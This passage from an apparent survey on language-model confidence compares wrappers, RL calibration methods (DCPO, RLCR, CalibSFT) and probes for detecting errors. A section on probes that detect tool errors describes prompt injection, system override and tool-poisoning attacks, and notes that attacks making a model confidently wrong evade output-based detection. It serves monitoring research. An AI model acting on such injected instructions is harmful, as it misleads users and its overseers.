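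The simpler wrapper asked the original model whether the answer was true and compared the logits of "True" and "False". Platt scaling on 500 TriviaQA questions turned the difference into a probability. The other wrapper, the *selector*, was a copy of the model with small trainable adapter matrices. Terven and colleagues trained it on 8,000 marked TriviaQA answers to predict correctness, then calibrated it on the same 500 questions. Both wrappers moved to NQ-Open without any refitting, and released an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold:

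| Measure | Original score: TriviaQA | NQ-Open | Selector: TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.648 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.237 | 0.154 | 0.172 |
| Answered, threshold 0.65 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 41% | 14.7% |
| Wrong among released answers | 23.0% | 63.2% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| Answered, threshold 0.85 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 4.3% |
| Wrong among released answers | 0% | 100% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

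(At the 0.85 threshold, the original score released only two TriviaQA answers and one NQ-Open answer, so its error rates there mean little.)

The selector still ranked answers well after the shift from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. Its AUROC fell by 0.065, half as much as the original score's, and was still higher on NQ-Open than the original score's had been on TriviaQA. However, its thresholds became unreliable. With accurate probabilities, fewer than 35% of the answers released at a threshold of 0.65 would be wrong, and fewer than 15% at 0.85, but the selector's error rates on NQ-Open were 45.7% and 33.8%.

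Terven and colleagues also scored each system using the threshold $\tau$, giving $1-\tau$ points for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector earned 0.042 points per question on TriviaQA and −0.012 on NQ-Open, where a system that never answered would have earned 0.

The extra labels alone don't explain the selector's lead. When Terven and colleagues refit the original score on the same 8,000 labels, its results hardly changed, so the selector must have learned something from the questions and answers that the original score didn't contain. It is less clear whether this counts as internal confidence. The selector starts from the same weights as the answering model, but the study didn't include a selector built from a different model, so it can't show whether the selector used privileged knowledge or simply learned to check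 answers.

The size of the failure is somewhat uncertain because the automatic grading counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched an accepted one. A review of 150 responses found that 40 marked wrong were right. ChatGPT proposed the review's labels and one person checked them. Most responses were not reviewed, but with these corrections the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, and its 95% interval included zero.

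The same study trained the answering model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. Across the two thresholds, the version with the best average score was wrong on 22.1% of the answers it gave on TriviaQA and 48.5% on NQ-Open, compared with 14.5% and 43.0% for the selector. Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, and each selector run took about 40 minutes. The results varied too much between runs to show which version was best, so they are evidence only about reinforcement learning with a small training budget.

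### Confidence trained on mathematics

Fan and colleagues used DCPO as a baseline for their method. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced DCPO to improve calibration without losing accuracy. It rewards the solution tokens for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens for being close to a target. As in CREDO, the target is halfway between the attempt's result and the model's success rate on the question.

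Ma and colleagues prove that honest confidence is optimal under squared-error and similar losses, but their reward uses absolute error, which doesn't reward honesty even with this averaged target. If the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the best report is 0.85 rather than the honest 0.7.

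Even so, DCPO did better in Ma and colleagues' experiments than a post-hoc classifier, a small neural network fitted after training to estimate confidence for a model trained only on correctness. Across five sets of mathematics problems, average ECE was 12.8% for DCPO and 27.1% for the classifier, and accuracy was almost the same. On MATH-500, DCPO had an AUROC of 0.861 and the classifier had 0.524.

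Ma and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are insufficient because reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation. Their experiment doesn't support this, because their classifier took token log-probabilities as input, not activations. It also used them poorly, since the plain probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, had an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.575 for the classifier. The separate output head in Fan and colleagues' study, which was much closer to a hidden-state probe than this classifier was, ranked mathematics answers better than DCPO did.

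All of DCPO's original mathematics tests stayed within the subject it had trained on. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, supply the missing test. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five methods and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, which covered trivia, reading and general reasoning. They reported ranking and calibration:

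| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 34.4% | 45.4% | 0.657 | 46.9% |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 31.5% | 43.9% | 0.642 | 51.5% |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 14.5% | 44.0% | 0.694 | 31.2% |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 12.2% | 44.0% | 0.681 | 32.4% |
| CoCA | 63.6% | 0.807 | 20.0% | 43.7% | 0.668 | 24.1% |
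| C3RL | 65.6% | 0.684 | 28.1% | 43.4% | 0.622 | 48.0% |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 16.9% | 43.7% | 0.699 | 24.0% |

The first four methods train answers and confidence together. ReDoubt starts from the model trained only on correctness and then rewards only its confidence. On mathematics, RLCR was better than ReDoubt on both ranking and calibration. On other subjects their ranking was almost equal, but ReDoubt's ECE was 7 points lower. This doesn't show that training confidence afterwards lowers ECE, because CoCA trained jointly and had almost the same ECE as ReDoubt on those subjects, and the methods use different rewards. ReDoubt's second stage also changes the model's weights, so it isn't a wrapper around a frozen predictor.

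DCPO failed in opposite ways on individual benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On DROP, a reading test, it was right 83.5% of the time and its confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of only 2.3%, but it ranked answers badly, with an AUROC of 0.593. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right only 21.0% of the time. Its confidence there was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 50.0%, though it ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.770.

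Wang and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to the model's habits before training. Three models they examined stated a few high numbers almost all the time, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that the model happens to write. If the model writes confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that number earns an expected reward $u_i$, the gradient on its logit is

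$$\pi_i\Bigl(u_i-\sum_j \pi_j u_j\Bigr).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the rest. Under a squared-error reward, the expected policy gradient towards 0.30 is about 0.004. It would be about 25 times as large if the model stated the two confidences equally often.

Their remedy is CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning that shows the model equal numbers of examples for every level of confidence. It reduced RLCR's ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects, and raised the AUROC on both. On its own, CalibSFT improved ranking on mathematics (0.719 to 0.799) but worsened it elsewhere (0.657 to 0.612). The additional reinforcement learning more than made up for this loss.

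### Probes and tool errors under attack

Language models increasingly act by calling software tools, for example to make a payment. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) fitted probes on ordinary runs of three models and tested the probes on new tasks, with and without attacks. The attacks were prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data that the model reads), system override and tool poisoning. Bhandari and Lingthep measured only how well each score ranked wrong tool calls above right ones.

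The rival scores needed no fitting. One was the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call, another used their average log-probability, and the third measured disagreement among four sampled calls. The probe did worst under system override:

| Model | Probe: no attack | System override | Entropy: no attack | System override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
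| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.431 | 0.736 | 0.758 |

Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons between the probe and its alternatives. Only six were significant after correcting for the number of tests, and all six involved Qwen2.5-14B under system override. There, the probe tended to rank wrong calls as safer than right ones. Under the other two attacks, no probe's AUROC fell by more than 0.03, and several rose.

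The comparison was unfair to the probes. They read the activations just before the model wrote the tool call, whereas the entropy came from the call itself. They also had very little training data, because the 1,027 ordinary steps were divided among three models and, in most cases, again among separate probes for each step of a task. The probes for all three models had a lower AUROC than entropy even without an attack, so the attacks can't be the main reason for the probes' lower scores.

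### Why the results differ

One explanation is that fitted readouts learn features that indicate errors only in the source data. Two results fit this well. Refitting the full probe on Qwen3-Coder to the new benchmark recovered much of the lost ranking performance, and CalibSFT improved ranking on mathematics but damaged it on other subjects. But Terven and colleagues' selector was also a fitted readout, and its ranking degraded less than the original score's did.

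These results may conflict because the new data was closer to the old in some studies than in others. TriviaQA and NQ-Open both contain short factual questions, while contest problems and library tasks call for different kinds of programming. Yax and colleagues also found that trained confidence tracked accuracy less well on questions far from the training data. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to establish that distance explains the conflict, including the type of readout, the number of labels and the subject.

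Output probabilities and agreement between samples need little or no fitting, so they can't go out of date in the same way, but they miss errors that a model makes consistently. Campos and colleagues measured agreement with EigenScore, the spread of activations across several sampled programs, and used it to predict whether at least half of the programs for a problem would work. Its AUROC across the three languages was 0.528 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.774 for output confidence on the same problems. Disagreement among samples detected tool errors much better, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

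Entropy's good results under system override don't show that it resists attacks in general. An attack that makes the model less certain is easy to detect from the outputs, but it is harder to detect one that makes the model confidently wrong, as the misleading text in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* did.

Harder questions also raise the base rate of error, which explains failures of calibration and thresholds better than failures of ranking. When Wang and colleagues moved an RLCR-trained model from MATH-500 to MinervaMath, a harder set, its accuracy fell by 39 percentage points but its average confidence fell by only 10. The selector ranked answers well on NQ-Open but still had high error rates there, which suggests the same problem. Refitting its two Platt scaling parameters on some graded NQ-Open answers would test this, but Terven and colleagues deliberately left the calibration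 unchanged.

Studies of the same methods also disagree. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy on mathematics to 56.5%, while DCPO scored 60.8%. Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate than DCPO and better at ranking answers. DCPO had the lower ECE in both studies, but RLCR had the lower ECE in Fan and colleagues' experiments. All three groups trained Qwen3-8B, so differences in training settings and test questions can matter more than the choice between RLCR and DCPO.

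The library could diagnose the problem by marking a sample of answers to its new questions and refitting each wrapper on them. If refitting the calibration parameters lowers the error rate again without withholding nearly every answer, the old ranking was good enough. If only a new probe helps, the old one had learned features that no longer apply. If nothing helps, the model's signals may contain little information about its errors on those questions. Campos and colleagues leave open how many new labels this would take.
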